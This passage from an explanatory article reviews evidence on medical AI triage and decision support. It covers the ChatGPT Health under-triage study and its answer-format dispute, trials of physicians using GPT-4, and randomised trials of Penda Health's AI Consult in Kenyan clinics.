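The 52% comes from 64 responses to four vignettes, which describe two illnesses, each with and without test results. ChatGPT Health under-triaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. In a supplementary test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis, it made no such errors in 128 responses. Across all 192 responses, the under-triage rate was 17%. Neither percentage estimates how often ChatGPT Health fails in real emergencies, because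 the researchers chose which illnesses to include.

The asthma result is still worrying. In one explanation, ChatGPT Health described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of respiratory failure, but played it down because he could still speak in full sentences. *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), an announcement from Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution, reports that the tool generally handled clear-cut emergencies correctly.

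The study also found a fault in a safeguard, a banner with a crisis line. For a man with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt gave only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the researchers added normal blood results, which had no bearing on his risk.

OpenAI objected to the study's method. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company also told Medical Economics that it built the product for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions. Ramaswamy and colleagues had told ChatGPT Health to choose a lettered option even if it would normally have asked a question first.

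Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested part of this objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in their region, so they used other models. On an asthma scenario of their own, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a lettered option, and in all 25 when it could reply in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count rose from 0 to 25. Two Claude models got all 25 right in both formats.

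That seems to support OpenAI, but the pattern reversed when the team ran six models on Ramaswamy's own vignettes:

| Format | Acceptable answers, 60 vignettes (%) | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer by letter | 81.8 | 17 |
| Rewritten in a patient's words, answer by letter | 84.4 | 21 |
| Rewritten in a patient's words, free-text answer | 78.7 | 50 |

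Every free-text answer counted as under-triage recommended same-day care. The scale has no same-day option between C (within 24 to 48 hours) and D (the emergency department now), and the model judges scored these answers as C. "See a doctor today" may be too slow for an asthma attack that an inhaler hasn't relieved, but it is much better advice than waiting two days, and a rate of 50% doesn't reflect that difference.

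Fraile Navarro and colleagues also found that 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient was asked to check or report. A single-message test can't measure whether doing so would have led to the right decision. OpenAI assumes in its reply that the follow-up helps, but it often didn't in the Oxford study, where people could talk to the models for as long as they liked.

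Newer models make fewer of these errors in some tests. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a November 2026 study of questions about breathing problems, found under-triage in 4.7% of ChatGPT-5.5's 150 responses, 9.3% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 13.3% of Grok 4.1's. Among each model's 50 high-risk responses, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%.

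A model's stated confidence is little help in spotting its mistakes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports 23 emergencies that chatbots rated as less urgent than they were. The chatbots declared high confidence in all 23 ratings, and in 96% of their answers overall.

### Doctors with GPT-4

The best-known early test of doctors using a model had discouraging results, although doctors might be expected to benefit more than the public because they know what information matters and can judge a diagnosis. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. The physicians had an hour for up to six cases. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored both the reasoning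 and the final diagnosis.

Physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% with only their usual sources. After adjustment, the difference was 2 points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that this interval rules out a large benefit for physicians but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median of 92%, but its lead over physicians using their usual sources is also very uncertain, with an interval from 2 to 30 points.

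Goh and colleagues suggested that the physicians may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them. The trial didn't test these explanations. GPT-4 didn't clearly save time either. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports averages of 519 seconds per case with GPT-4 and 565 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

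A second trial had a better result. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians worked through five cases about what to do for a patient, and half of the physicians used GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 did better and spent longer on each case, according to Mitchell (2025) in *Better Together*, an announcement from the Boston hospital where some of the researchers work. The extra time may have contributed to the better results.

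Both trials used GPT-4, so its exam scores can't explain why it helped physicians in one and made no clear difference in the other. The task and the way physicians used the model must have mattered. Both trials also used written cases, so neither could show whether patients would have been better off.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Evidence on actual patients comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year of supervised practice. Penda built AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to check an officer's notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The officer must read a red alert before continuing.

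In an earlier version, officers had to click a button to get feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. The new version runs automatically whenever an officer finishes a section of the notes. This avoids some of the trouble the Oxford participants had, because officers don't have to decide when to consult the model or write a question for it. They still have to write good notes and decide whether to follow the advice.

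*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of that group's patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda and OpenAI staff ran the study, including Karan Singhal, who had led the work on Med-PaLM 2 at Google.

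Researchers outside both companies then led a more rigorous trial, though some Penda staff took part. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Physicians who didn't know which group a patient was in judged whether treatment had failed.

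| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical officers | 52 | 51 |
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 | 17 |

AI Consult didn't significantly reduce treatment failure. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool, but after adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI Consult group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585.

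The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers had planned it to detect a drop in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Their results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. For the same reason, they caution that the similar numbers of serious events don't prove the tool is equally safe, although reviewers linked none of those events to it.

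AI Consult did improve the officers' notes. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times as high with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

The earlier study helps explain how care could improve on paper without a visible effect on patients. Its figures imply that reviewers found a diagnostic error in about a third of the visits without AI Consult and a treatment error in more than half. Yet treatment failed in only about 2% of patients in the trial. Most such errors evidently don't lead to treatment failure within two weeks, perhaps because many infections that bring people to a clinic clear up anyway. Preventing some of the errors would therefore change the failure rate very little.

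Officers also ignored a lot of good advice, a problem that a model with a higher exam score would do little to fix. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%. The experts thought the officer's decision about whether to follow the advice was unjustified in 72% of cases.

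A few people can still benefit greatly even if the average doesn't show it. One clinical officer, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed, in an infant she would otherwise have sent home. A trial of this size is too small to detect such rare benefits or rare cases of serious harm.

Few other studies measure what happens to patients. *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (Jain, Wu and Wang, 2026), based on a search for studies published from 2011 to 2025, describes the effects of these tools on patient outcomes as uncertain.

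### From a capability test to a clinical trial

In *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare*, McKinney, Vu and colleagues (2026) distinguish tests of a model's general capability from tests of a particular clinical use. They say that multiple-choice tests such as MedQA give an early signal, but that experts increasingly consider them insufficient for judging clinical readiness. Further steps include silent deployment and randomised trials. In a silent deployment, a model runs on current patients' records, but the staff treating them don't see its output.

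The primer doesn't attach a permitted claim to each step, but what a step measures limits what a developer can reasonably claim from it:

| Step | What it measures | Claim that a good result would support |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions or other fixed tasks | Answers to prepared questions | The model does better than another on this test |
| Expert review of output for one use | Quality of, say, draft discharge summaries | Clinicians find its drafts acceptable |
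| Silent deployment | Accuracy on current patients | It is accurate on patients at this hospital |
| Randomised trial of decisions | Choices made with and without the model | People decide better with it |
| Randomised trial of patient outcomes | Recovery, complications, deaths | Patients do better when staff use it |

"Outperforms GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2" is a claim about exam scores. Goh's trials tested doctors' decisions, and the randomised Penda trial tested patient outcomes. A good result on one of these measures doesn't guarantee a good result on the next. AI Consult passed expert review and improved the officers' notes, but the researchers couldn't show that it helped patients recover.

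The later steps also have problems. McKinney and colleagues point out that researchers have to choose between outcomes they can easily trace to the model, such as the quality of a note, and outcomes that matter more but have many other causes, such as death. A trial result also applies to one version of a model in one setting. The primer recommends using the same version throughout a study, and Agweyu and colleagues expect newer models to do better than GPT-4o, the one they tested, which was about two years old when their results appeared.

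Medical device regulators normally judge a particular product for a stated use. A MedQA score doesn't fit that approach well because it measures a model, often with a special prompt, rather than the product patients or doctors will use. The first Penda study needed approval from Kenya's health ministry, its digital health agency, the county government and an ethics committee, even though clinical officers made every final decision.

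Consumer chatbots reach people with no clinician in between. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that these chatbots may need safety evaluation before release, as medical devices do, and should at least be shown in outside tests to handle emergencies safely. The dispute over their 52% figure suggests that a regulator would also have to specify how to test, because changing only the answer format moved the under-triage rate from 21% to 50%.
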